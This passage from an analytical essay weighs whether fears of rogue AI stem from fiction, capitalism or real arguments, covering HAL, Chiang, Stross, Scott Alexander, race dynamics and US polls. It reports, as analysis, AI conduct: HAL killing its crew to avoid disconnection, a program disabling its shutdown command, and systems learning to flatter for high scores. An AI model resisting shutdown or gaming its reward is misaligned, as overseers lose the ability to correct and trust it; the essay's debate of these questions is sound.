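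Heffernan argues that HAL influenced research, and as evidence she cites a 2018 talk in which Stork asked whether anyone could now design a computer to match HAL's capabilities. The talk shows that researchers admired what HAL could do, but they could try to build a computer that talks as well as HAL without being afraid of it. Heffernan does not name a researcher who began to worry about AI because of the film.

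### Why HAL kills

Wilks calls HAL "malign", but the film and the novel give it more specific reasons to kill.

In the film, HAL runs a spaceship travelling to Jupiter. It warns the two waking astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. They find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. The astronauts go into a pod where HAL cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips through the window. It then kills Poole during a spacewalk and turns off the life support of three hibernating colleagues. When Bowman asks to be let back in, HAL tells him that it knows about the plan and the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

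HAL's motive for the murders is fairly clear, but the film never explains HAL's original mistake. It offers a clue after Bowman disconnects HAL, when a recording reveals that only HAL had known the true purpose of the voyage.

In Clarke's novel, HAL starts making mistakes because its orders conflict with its design. Its makers designed it to process information without distortion, but officials ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Its false report about the antenna is an attempt to break the link with Earth, though HAL cannot admit this even to itself. When the astronauts threaten to disconnect it, HAL thinks it will die, because it has never slept and does not know that it could wake up again.

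Kubrick gave a third explanation in the same 1970 interview. He said HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible.

Each account suits a different reading. In the novel, official secrecy is to blame, which suits a social reading. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) quotes the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, who sees HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame human error. Kubrick's explanation suits this reading. The murders in the film suit a literal reading, because HAL wants to complete a task and expects the crew to switch it off. This motive does not require the emotions that Kubrick thought HAL would need.

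### A robot who believes in stories

Heffernan thinks Kubrick later lost faith in the scientists. In the early 1970s Kubrick bought the rights to Brian Aldiss's short story "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long" and worked on an adaptation for decades. Steven Spielberg made the film after Kubrick's death in 1999, and it came out in 2001 as *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

The film takes place after rising seas have flooded coastal cities. A company called Cybertronics builds David, a robot boy who loves whoever activates him. A couple whose own son is in suspended animation take David home. When their son recovers, they come to see David as dangerous, and the mother abandons him in a wood. She has read him *Pinocchio*, so he goes looking for the Blue Fairy, who he believes will turn him into a real boy. He finds only a statue of her, in a submerged amusement park, and waits in front of it for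 two thousand years.

The title of Heffernan's article comes from the film's words for people, "orga", and machines, "mecha". She compares David with the AI industry because neither can distinguish fiction from fact. David insists that stories are real, and his maker, Dr Hobby, profits from promising to turn mecha into orga. Hobby's company keeps selling robots while the world floods, which connects the film with Heffernan's claim about displacement. When later robots free David from the ice, he touches the Blue Fairy and she shatters.

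There is good evidence that Kubrick wanted a fairy tale. He called the project a fable and wanted to name it after Pinocchio, and Aldiss complained that he could not get rid of the Blue Fairy. Clarke also wrote a version, which Kubrick hated and told him to tear up.

It is less clear that Kubrick had stopped believing in intelligent machines. Aldiss said that Kubrick always wanted to include the eventual triumph of the robots, and in the finished film highly intelligent robots have outlived humanity. Kubrick had also read and consulted Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to succeed humans. Even if the film is a fairy tale, it shows machines evolving much as Moravec imagined. Its climate disaster is a warning about people, but that does not make its robots a satire on the belief in thinking machines.

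Hermann reads the film as a story about human failings. The discarded robots whom crowds torture for fun stand for people who have suffered similar cruelty, and David's story is a melodrama about a child's fear of abandonment. This reading accounts for more of what happens on screen, since most of the film is about David and his mother and little of it is about the industry.

### Does the origin of a belief matter?

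Even if Heffernan were right that everyone who fears rogue AI got the idea from fiction, that alone would not show that the fear is mistaken. To conclude that it did would be the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging whether a belief is true solely by its origin.

The atomic bomb is a counterexample. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. He later said he had wanted to keep his patent on the idea secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean. Szilard's fear came partly from a novel, but it proved justified because physicists found a material that could sustain a chain reaction.

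Heffernan can avoid the genetic fallacy by making a *debunking argument*, which holds that a belief lacks support because its cause has no connection with its truth. Suppose a woman believes her train leaves at six because she dreamed it. Even if the train does leave at six, the dream gives her no reason to think so, because she could have had the same dream whatever the timetable. If she then checks the timetable and finds a train at six, her belief has support, and it no longer matters that it began with a dream.

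So anyone who wants to debunk the idea of AI risk by tracing it to fiction must also show that those who hold it have no independent support for it. Heffernan claims this when she says that fiction often stands in place of proof, and Turing's leap from cleverer machines to machines in control is a clear example. Good's argument is not an example of fiction replacing proof, because each of its steps can be right or wrong regardless of what he had been reading.

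The same applies to the people Heffernan criticises today. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that there are very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. She replies that he regards violence and manipulation as signs of intelligence and projects them onto machines. Perhaps he does, but his remark is also a generalisation about the living world. A critic could answer it by showing that it does not hold for machines that people design.

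Her account of the institutes has the same limitation. It shows that donors including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped a small group gain influence. That is a reason to examine the group's work carefully, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

If fear of rogue machines does replace guilt about environmental damage, it should be more common among people in the industry who avoid discussing that damage than among those who discuss it openly. Heffernan does not report this comparison.

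### What robot films should do to a 10% estimate

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much frightening robot films should change someone's estimate of AI risk. Suppose a woman has considered the technical arguments and puts the chance that rogue AI will one day cause a catastrophe at 10%. She then remembers how many films there are about murderous robots. As with the scenes in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, how much she should revise her estimate depends on how likely such films would be if the danger were real, compared with if it were not.

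Suppose the answer is 90% in both cases.

chance that the danger is real, given the films = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.09 ÷ 0.90 = 10%

Her estimate stays where it was. Now suppose such films would be only 60% likely if the danger were not real.

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 = about 14%

These figures are invented, but they show that the films should raise her estimate only if she can establish that a real danger made such films more likely. That might happen if scientists saw the danger first and told film-makers about it. But then the scientists' reasons would be the real evidence. If she had already taken those reasons into account, counting the films as well would mean counting the same evidence twice.

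Hermann's work suggests that the two likelihoods are close. She argues that writers mostly choose the kind of AI their drama requires, rather than drawing the drama from AI. They can make an artificial character a villain, a victim or a hero to suit the plot, and a human actor usually plays it. The fear of losing control of our creations is also much older than computers, as the legend of the golem and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* show. Fiction would probably have included killer robots even if real ones could never be dangerous.

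The calculation also shows that a debunking argument can justify removing only the films' effect on the woman's estimate. If the films had wrongly led her to raise it from 10% to 30%, Heffernan would be right to talk her back down to 10%. To justify a lower estimate, Heffernan would need to find a fault in the technical arguments or offer other evidence that the danger is small.

Hermann, like Heffernan, also makes claims about real machines. She thinks that machines have no intentions, that reading films literally hides this, and that the real risks come from governments and companies that use AI to score, manipulate and monitor people. Her account of how stories work does not establish these claims, but she also supports them with facts about the AI of the time, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which had no personal interests, and the robot Sophia, whose actions followed a script.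 These facts are relevant, but she published them in 2021 and they describe particular systems, so they cannot show what later ones will do.

### Films as warnings

People who cite films in support of AI risk fail the same test. When James Cameron said in 2023 that he had warned everyone in 1984, he was treating *The Terminator* as a prediction. He might have had good reasons for making one, but the film doesn't strengthen them.

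Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute devoted to AI risk, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the films were historical cases. A forecaster can give several outcomes and attach a probability to each, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill in the details. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. Yudkowsky also worried that a film can determine which possibilities people consider, even if they know it is fiction.

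In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the transhumanists in Heffernan's history, described a related problem that he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories. He observed that film-makers do not show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because it would be dull to watch. But he thought such an extinction might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots.

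Heffernan's history does not mention these warnings, in which two of the best-known advocates of concern about AI rejected fictional evidence long before she accused their movement of relying on it. Fiction may still have influenced them, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

Hermann objects to a newer use of fiction in films presented as science communication. Her examples include *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary from two Cambridge research institutes about whether machines could be conscious. Between interviews with experts, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out of its cage. This would be an ordinary plot in a thriller, but viewers of a documentary may take it as information. Her objection is a good one whether or not the danger is real, because casting a child makes the AI look human and doesn't help viewers understand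 how a real system works.

Good-story bias can also make people too sceptical. Someone who thinks of AI risk as robots with red eyes may reject it because that picture is silly, and never consider a program that quietly disables its own shutdown command. Such a program would make a poor film, so by Bostrom's reasoning people are likely to underestimate it.

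## Is the fear of AI a fear of capitalism?

Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer whose story was the basis for the film *Arrival* (2016), thinks technologists fear superintelligent machines because they imagine the machines behaving like their own companies. Heffernan's explanation relies on fiction and guilt about the environment, while Chiang's relies on a comparison between companies and imagined machines. Other writers have since used this comparison for different purposes.

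### The strawberry picker

Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (BuzzFeed News, December 2017) begins with an example Elon Musk had given to *Vanity Fair*. Musk imagined a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang's argument from this example has five steps.

1. The strawberry picker pursues one goal, ignores the cost to everyone else and lets nobody stop it.
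2. Technology start-ups behave in the same way. They want to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and escape regulation.
3. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that the machine could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems.
4. Nothing about machines therefore explains why technologists expect the strawberry picker, but the likeness to their own companies does.
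5. Technologists have imagined their own conduct as a monster, and the public should worry about the companies instead.

Chiang's evidence for the second step includes Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and a scheme in which Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He also considers a more cynical explanation, that technology companies talk about dangerous AI to distract people from what they do with users' data. If so, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but he was complacent about AI. Chiang concludes that the fear is probably sincere. He asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism but doesn't ask them to abandon it.

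The third step is the weakest. If there are good reasons to expect a machine with a goal to behave like the strawberry picker, technologists may expect it for those reasons, and their belief needs no psychological explanation. Instrumental convergence is supposed to be such a reason. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more with more computers, and none after someone switched it off, so even Chiang's mathematician might come into conflict with people. The argument holds only under certain conditions, as the file-sorting program showed, but Chiang would have to answer it before concluding that technologists are only describing themselves.

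He also finds it odd that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world but never ask whether this was a good idea. He calls the missing ability insight, and says corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. This comparison undermines his objection, because if a company can carry on despite the insight of the people who run it, a machine could also understand that nobody wants so many strawberries and still keep picking them.

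### Denmark and ExxonMobil

In March 2021, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Chiang what was behind the worry that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Chiang replied that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, are "best understood as fears about capitalism". This is a much broader claim than the one in his essay, which was about technologists. To support it, he imagined the whole world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then worry much less about any new technology.

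The test works well for unemployment, since a cashier who could count on an income and health care would have less reason to fear an automated checkout. But it works badly for the danger Klein had asked about, because free child care would not protect a Dane from a strawberry-picking AI that turned their town into a field. Chiang accepted that some technology would still be harmful in such a world, and said people could then judge it on its merits.

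Ted Chiang compared AI with the management consultancy McKinsey in a *New Yorker* essay, which Schneier praised in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023). Managers can use either to cut jobs and deflect blame for the decision. He worried that AI would help companies make people's lives worse even if it always obeyed its instructions.

Chiang made this point more sharply in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*. He imagined that engineers had solved misalignment and built a highly capable AI that did exactly what its owner told it to, and asked whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have it. If the AI instead did what was best for the world, whatever its owner wanted, he thought ExxonMobil would never buy it.

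Chiang makes a good case that a machine can obey its owner and still be dangerous, as Ash is in *Alien*, but this doesn't show that disobedient machines are safe. Chiang also leaves out machines that obey only within limits. A company might buy an AI that followed orders but refused to break the law, just as it employs accountants who follow orders but are supposed to refuse to falsify the books.

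### What Chiang claims about AI itself

Only Chiang's claims about the machines themselves bear on whether they are dangerous. In 2017 he pointed out that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go better than anyone, were no use for cooking scrambled eggs. He told Klein that software was still simpler than an amoeba and would have to progress through the equivalents of an ant, a mouse and a dog before it reached that of a chimpanzee. He thought people would be making it suffer long before it could threaten anyone. In the *New Yorker* essay on McKinsey, he said he was not very convinced that AI might develop its own goals and prevent people from turning it off.

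Progress in AI does not have to follow the order in which abilities evolved in animals. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs while robots still lacked many of the abilities of a mouse. This removes one reason for ruling out a sudden jump past human ability, though it does not prove that one will happen.

Chiang has also argued against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as saying that the idea becomes less plausible "the more we scrutinize" its assumptions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. In *Import AI 458* (2026), he compares the technology he expects with a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without outside help, and he thinks this technology could arrive within two years. Clark knows the technology well but has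 a commercial interest in it, and his forecast is not yet evidence that Chiang is wrong.

In the interview with Crockett, Chiang said that AI systems lack preferences and will for the foreseeable future. He may be right if he means that they do not feel desires, but the file-sorting program disabled its shutdown command without having any feelings. If he means that AI systems never act as though they prefer one outcome to another, researchers can test that by observing their behaviour.

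### Stross's slow AIs

The British novelist Charles Stross used the similarities between companies and AI to make predictions. He gave a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017 and published the text the following month. When a reader asked who had copied whom, he said he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the speech and had been writing about the idea since 2010.

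Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They can replace any of their human parts, including the chief executive. He compares them with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Stross teased Musk, who was worried about such a machine, by saying that his own companies were already maximisers, Tesla of batteries and SpaceX of cargo in orbit.

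Stross explicitly applies instrumental convergence to business. One company may want to brew beer and another to sell life insurance, but both need revenue, or they will go bankrupt or a larger company will take them over. They usually earn it by selling their product. Sometimes changing the rules is easier, and Stross describes how the car industry and its allies spent money lobbying to get laws and towns that suited the car.

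Governments have restrained companies before, for example by requiring cars to have seat belts and crumple zones. But regulators often come from the industries they regulate, and they are slow. By the time a European court ruled in December 2017 that Uber was a taxi service, the company had been expanding for eight years. Stross expects the law to do even worse against newer kinds of AI, because software changes faster than any company.

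His more specific forecasts include personalised political propaganda, apps designed to be addictive, and faked video that almost anyone would be able to make within ten years. The forecast about faked video was good, since cheap programs can now produce it. However, he based it on early face-swapping software and did not need to compare companies with AI to make it. He ends with an app that rewards its users for attacking people in a group its developer hates. A reader in the MetaFilter discussion *Dude you broke the future* (2018) thought this example went too far.

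All of these forecasts concern harm that people and companies do with AI. Stross saw little evidence that self-directed machines were coming, and dismissed the singularity, the idea of runaway machine intelligence, as Christianity in disguise. He reasoned that anything that looks like a religion probably is one. This argument is weak because people can hold a belief with religious fervour and still be right.

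### A will that nobody controls

Boing Boing (2017) summarised Stross's speech as saying that executives are projecting their fears of "the businesses they nominally command" onto computers. The word "nominally" suggests that they fear something they work for but cannot control, whereas Chiang thinks technologists see their own ruthlessness in the machine.

In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) develop this second explanation, arguing that nightmares about AI reflect the violence and alienation of capitalism. Their first chapter uses the oil industry as an example. An oil well can extract oil, but once it belongs to a company that has to make a profit, it must. The directors who seem to decide this have little choice, because shareholders will replace a chief executive who earns too little and competitors will take over the market of a company that falls behind. Blix and Glimmer call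 the result a "will without a willer".

An example shows how a company could have such a will. Suppose half the chief executives of 100 oil companies would refuse a profitable but destructive project. Each year the owners replace 20% of those who would refuse and only 5% of the others. They never ask candidates about their scruples, so half of the new executives would refuse too. The number who would refuse still falls from 50 towards 20, even though no executive changes their mind and nobody plans to fill the industry with people who would say yes.

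Blix and Glimmer go too far when they write that no chief executive is properly free to choose otherwise. The will to profit is better described as a strong pressure than as a command. In the example, which uses invented numbers, 20 of the executives would still choose otherwise, and more would if owners were slower to dismiss them. Some executives are also hard to dismiss. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him if the company makes too little profit.

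Blix and Glimmer explain how this pressure becomes a fear of AI. People find it hard to imagine a will that belongs to nobody. They also find it hard to read a chatbot's fluent text without imagining a mind behind it, as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues argued in a paper on language models. According to Blix and Glimmer, people combine the two by imagining an intelligent machine with the only will they have seen at work in technology, the endless drive for profit. In the story of the paperclip maximiser, they blame the machine's intelligence for what is really the behaviour of capital.

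The fear also depends on class. Blix and Glimmer suggest that a worker who fears an AI uprising may be thinking of tools that workers made and that now rule them, but that the same story can express a fear of revolution.

This is an ingenious account of how a person could come to fear AI, but Blix and Glimmer call it a suspicion, and their first chapter does not test it on anyone who has the fear. Turing and Good were also writing about machines in control decades before any computer could hold a conversation, so convincing chatbots cannot explain where the idea came from, though they might explain why it has recently become popular. Some on the left are unconvinced by the book too. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Villarreal (2025) thinks it has merits but relies so heavily on familiar academic theory that it prevents a broader discussion of AI.

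Still, some people in the industry write as if nobody were in charge. Clark, a co-founder of one of the leading companies, discusses slowing AI development to give people more time, but only "if it was possible". Clark therefore does not assume that anyone can choose the pace.

### A psychiatrist on projection

The best-known reply to Chiang came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) accepts that companies and dangerous AI are alike. He thinks both are optimisers, processes that push relentlessly towards a narrow target. Evolution optimises for reproduction, politics for electability and companies for money. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligent machine could likewise understand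 what people value without caring about it.

Alexander is puzzled that Chiang treats the likeness between companies and AI as a reason to dismiss the threat from AI. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody concludes that there are no black holes in space. He thinks Chiang's argument is even stranger because companies and AI share a real mechanism. He compares it to saying that there will never be fusion power stations because they would resemble stars.

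Alexander also distrusts explaining fears as projection. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children and decide that she unconsciously hates them herself. They are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. A clever interpreter can find a resemblance between almost any theory and the people who believe it, and Alexander invents two examples to illustrate this. In the first, superstar physicists imagined stars that suck in everything around them because they themselves took resources from the humanities. In the second, Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. Critics of *Body Snatchers* face the same problem when they count parallels that would fit any reading.

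His last objection is that the idea of AI risk did not begin in Silicon Valley. He credits it to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago. He says the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took it up before the billionaires did. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that film stars worry about global warming, recalls the sexual harassment in Hollywood, and decides that global warming is a projection of their guilt.

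Alexander is right about the history, and he could have started earlier, because Good was warning about the extermination of humanity in 1959. This history refutes the claim, which Chiang does seem to make, that Silicon Valley invented the danger in its own image. But Chiang also asks why so many technologists find the idea convincing, and the history doesn't answer that question. An idea from Oxford may still appeal to them because it resembles their work.

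The comparison with black holes and DNA is also a little unfair, because those resemblances are puns and Alexander has already said that the resemblance between companies and AI is real. In the comments, he wrote that he would answer Chiang's argument about AI when Chiang made one. Another commenter, Sniffnoy, pointed out that Chiang's essay does make one, by claiming that superintelligence could take almost any form. Alexander's post does not answer that claim in detail, although it links to a longer explanation of why he thinks a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

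### Does Chiang need to refute AI risk?

Other commenters defended Chiang. One of them, komponisto, said Chiang was writing about capitalism and arguing that it is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. Someone who argues this way does not need to show that AI is safe. Similarly, if a man who smokes forty cigarettes a day worries that his boiler will leak carbon monoxide, his doctor can tell him, without examining the boiler, that he is already inhaling the gas from his cigarettes.

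This is the best reading of Chiang's main argument, and it avoids the genetic fallacy because it draws no conclusion about machines. It also makes the comparison more useful to him, since the more seriously readers take the strawberry picker, the more they should worry about companies that behave like it.

The defence does not cover the whole essay. Chiang also writes that nobody needs to worry about Google's DeepMind research division, and that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. Those sentences do tell readers to worry less about AI. The headline Alexander quotes, which an editor may have written, makes the choice starker by saying that the real danger to civilisation isn't AI but runaway capitalism. The defence fits Chiang's later remarks even less well. His claims that machines lack preferences and that an intelligence explosion is implausible are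 about AI, so he needs evidence about AI to support them.

### How much is a corporation like an AI?

Both sides in this dispute use the comparison between companies and AI without examining it closely. The table compares an ordinary large company with the kind of AI people fear, one that can plan and act for itself.

| | A large company | A capable AI system acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Has several, including revenue, growth and the wishes of whoever runs it | Has whatever goals its training produced, possibly including some that nobody intended |
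| **Speed** | Takes weeks or years over major decisions | Could take many decisions in a second |
| **Human workers** | Needs them for most of what it does | Needs people to supply power and equipment, but not to carry out each decision |
| **Copying itself** | Has to hire and train people for each new branch | Could run the same program on any suitable computer it can reach |
| **Law** | Can own property, be sued and lose its licence | Is not a legal person, so a court has to act against its developer or user |

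The MetaFilter reader "allegedly" objected to Stross's comparison because companies live among customers, rivals and governments and adjust to them, whereas a paperclip maximiser has one arbitrary goal and never adjusts it. Stross partly agrees, since he says existing companies have several agendas. But a real AI system may not have a single goal either. Companies and trained AI systems are most alike in following what somebody measures. A manager who earns a bonus for quarterly sales may neglect everything else, and a system that earns a high score for answers people like may learn to flatter them.

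The other differences mostly make the machine harder to control. Stross thinks the law is already too slow for companies, so it would be much too slow for something that acts in seconds. A fault in an AI system is present in every copy, whereas a bad manager at one branch of a bank does not make the other branches bad. A court can order a developer to switch a system off, but the order is little use if the system has learned to prevent a shutdown.

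The most important difference may be that a company needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Chiang told Crockett that large companies behave much worse than most of the people who work for them, so this safeguard is clearly imperfect, but it has some value. Suppose an illegal scheme needs the cooperation of 50 employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one will refuse is about 64%. If obedient software replaces 45 of them, the chance falls to about 10%. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but replacing them with obedient software would still make a refusal less likely.

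The example suggests that AI could make companies more like the machines in Musk's story. In the spoken version of *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross said a company keeps workers only while they do their jobs more efficiently than software could. A company that had replaced nearly everyone would be much faster and would have few employees left to object. The danger could come from software that obeyed the owners or from software that disobeyed them.

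So the likeness is not a reason to dismiss AI risk. Anyone who fears companies because they pursue narrow targets has reason to fear a machine that does the same with fewer restraints, if engineers can build one. Companies have already harmed people, whereas the machine in the right-hand column of the table is still partly hypothetical.

### Competition as a cause of AI risk

Capitalism could contribute to the dangers of AI, although Chiang and Alexander write as though readers had to choose which of the two to fear. Competition between companies could be one cause of AI risk, because a company that fears its rivals may spend less time making sure its systems are safe.

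Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend another six months testing a new system. If both do the tests, each will earn $10 billion. If only one does, it will earn $2 billion and its rival, which reaches the market sooner, will earn $15 billion. If neither does, each will earn $7 billion. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them. As a result, each earns $7 billion instead of $10 billion, and the public gets two less thoroughly tested systems.

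The figures are invented, but the example makes precise Blix and Glimmer's idea of a will that nobody controls. Both chief executives might sincerely prefer to wait, yet each can truthfully say that if their company held back, the other would not. Changing the rules for both companies would be more likely to stop them than appealing to either executive's conscience.

Two commenters on Alexander's post took the combined view in 2018. One, danielsodash, suggested worrying about both dangers and thought capitalism "running away with AI" was possible. The other, yodelyak, argued that companies devoted to money were the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so making society less devoted to money would be one way to reduce the risk.

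More prominent people have since said something similar. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter complaining that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control. They asked for a pause of at least six months. The Center for AI Safety also lists races between companies and between countries as a source of catastrophic risk. Bengio has separately warned about the concentration of power and capital among the few people who develop AI, so he is concerned about both catastrophe and wealth.

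Musk's signature does not fit Chiang's diagnosis well, because Chiang thought technologists had hidden their fear of unchecked competition in a story about a machine, and Musk was complaining about the competition openly. Yet within four months he announced his own AI company. That fits the remark in Chiang's essay that such men object to ruthlessness only when somebody else might be better at it. It is also consistent with the example of the two companies, in which even someone who wants everybody to wait has a reason not to wait alone.

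A defender of markets could reply that competition also rewards safety, because customers avoid faulty products. This is true of faults that customers notice and that harm them, but much less true of a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, as the managers of *Westworld* show.

Capitalism is also not the only source of competition. In 1998 Good gave international rivalry as his reason for thinking that nobody could stop the machines from taking over. Two governments that feared each other could skip the same tests even if neither sought a profit. Even in a world run on Danish principles, engineers would have to work out how to give a machine the aims they intended, though less competition would give them more time to do it.

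## What audiences fear and whether films are the cause

Chiang, Heffernan, and Blix and Glimmer all explain why people fear intelligent machines, but none tested their explanations by questioning people. Pollsters have asked Americans about automation since at least 1965, and social scientists have studied whether films affect the answers.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

In 2019 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted about 300 works on AI into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear. The examples in the last column are additions to their scheme.

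| Hope | Fear | An example of the fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Immortality**: people live much longer | **Inhumanity**: they lose their identity | *RoboCop*: a company rebuilds a policeman and tries to erase his memory |
| **Ease**: machines do the work | **Obsolescence**: nobody needs people any more | *R.U.R.*: robots replace every workman |
| **Gratification**: machines satisfy people's desires | **Alienation**: people no longer need each other | *The Stepford Wives*: husbands prefer robots to their wives |
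| **Dominance**: machines give their owners power over others | **Uprising**: machines turn on people | *The Terminator*: a defence network attacks both sides |

In each pair, the hope depends on people staying in control. For example, the husbands in Stepford have everything they wanted, while their wives have lost control completely.

Critics find company power in many of these films, but it is listed among the hopes rather than the fears, because dominance appeals to whoever owns the machine.

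Cave and Dihal surveyed both fiction and non-fiction, mainly from the English-speaking West of the 20th and 21st centuries. Heffernan objects to combining the two. Mixing them does little harm in a catalogue of people's hopes and fears, but it would matter if someone used the catalogue to argue that engineers got their fears from novelists, because that argument requires separating the novels from the engineers' forecasts.

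The catalogue also does not show how common each kind of story is, because Cave and Dihal did not select the works at random. Their later survey of influential films does not show this either, because it counted the researchers on screen rather than the killer machines.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022, when the figure was 38%, and the summer of 2023, when it had already reached 52%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The number of films about killer machines grew very little in those eight months, so films alone are a poor explanation for the jump. They could still have influenced how people interpreted the new chatbots.

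In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Mudede thinks films about robot soldiers and housemaids make audiences forget about their wages, but any such effect has not stopped most Americans from expecting AI to reduce jobs.

People are less worried about their own jobs. In early 2026, 29% of the adults surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Another 30% were not working, so about four in ten workers were worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar pattern a year earlier. Americans expected job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

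The Annenberg survey also allows a rough test of Chiang's claim that people would worry much less about technology if they lived in a country like Denmark. Most Americans over 65 have a public pension and public health insurance, and 73% of the over-65s surveyed were not working. In the summer of 2026, 30% of this age group expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 47% of adults under 30. The difference is in the direction Chiang would predict. AI use does not explain the gap, because older people used AI less and people who never used it were gloomier than heavy users. But the old and the young differ in many other ways, and the question was about AI in general, not machines that escape control.

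Many people also fear that AI will harm human relationships. In Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), majorities thought AI was bad for people's ability to form meaningful relationships and to think creatively. Elon University's *Poll*, for which SSRS questioned 1,005 adults in July 2025, covered twelve human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. For each one, more people expected AI to do harm than good over the next ten years. These worries are close to Sontag's fear that people could become more like machines.

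Distrust of AI companies is at least as widespread. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that only 5% of Americans in Quinnipiac's 2025 poll thought the people and companies developing AI represented their interests. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country than the government.

Fewer polls cover loss of control. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, 28% were somewhat concerned and 25% were not concerned at all. Android Central reports a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too intelligent for people to control, and 53% thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

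These figures are high, but they depend on the question. Fox News found that 79% of voters thought they controlled technology and 20% thought it controlled them. A person can control her phone today and still doubt that anyone will control a much more intelligent machine later. The phrase "AI dominating humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a machine that disobeys its owner or one whose owner uses it to dominate everybody else.

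The polls show that all four fears are common, so a critic who wants to connect killer machines with a widespread fear has several to choose from. They do not establish which fear is the greatest, because each pollster used a different question and scale.

### From 1965 to 2026

Marist Poll cites a 1965 Louis Harris survey in which only 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work, while more than three in four expected it to make no difference to them. Films about dangerous computers, including *Dr. Strangelove*, were already in cinemas, but the survey shows little sign that workers secretly dreaded being replaced.

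The fear of dehumanising systems appears more clearly in the next decade. Creative Computing (1976) published a survey in which more than a third of respondents thought computers dehumanised society to some extent. About a quarter thought computers took more jobs than they created. Among the adults, 92% agreed that a person could not escape the influence of computers.

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good. According to Monmouth University, 39% expected more harm, 20% more good, and 29% equal amounts of each. When Monmouth repeated the question, the answers were slightly more pessimistic. Gallup (2026) has since found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, the same share as in 1987, and 52% think it does equal amounts of both, which leaves at most 9% who think it does more good.

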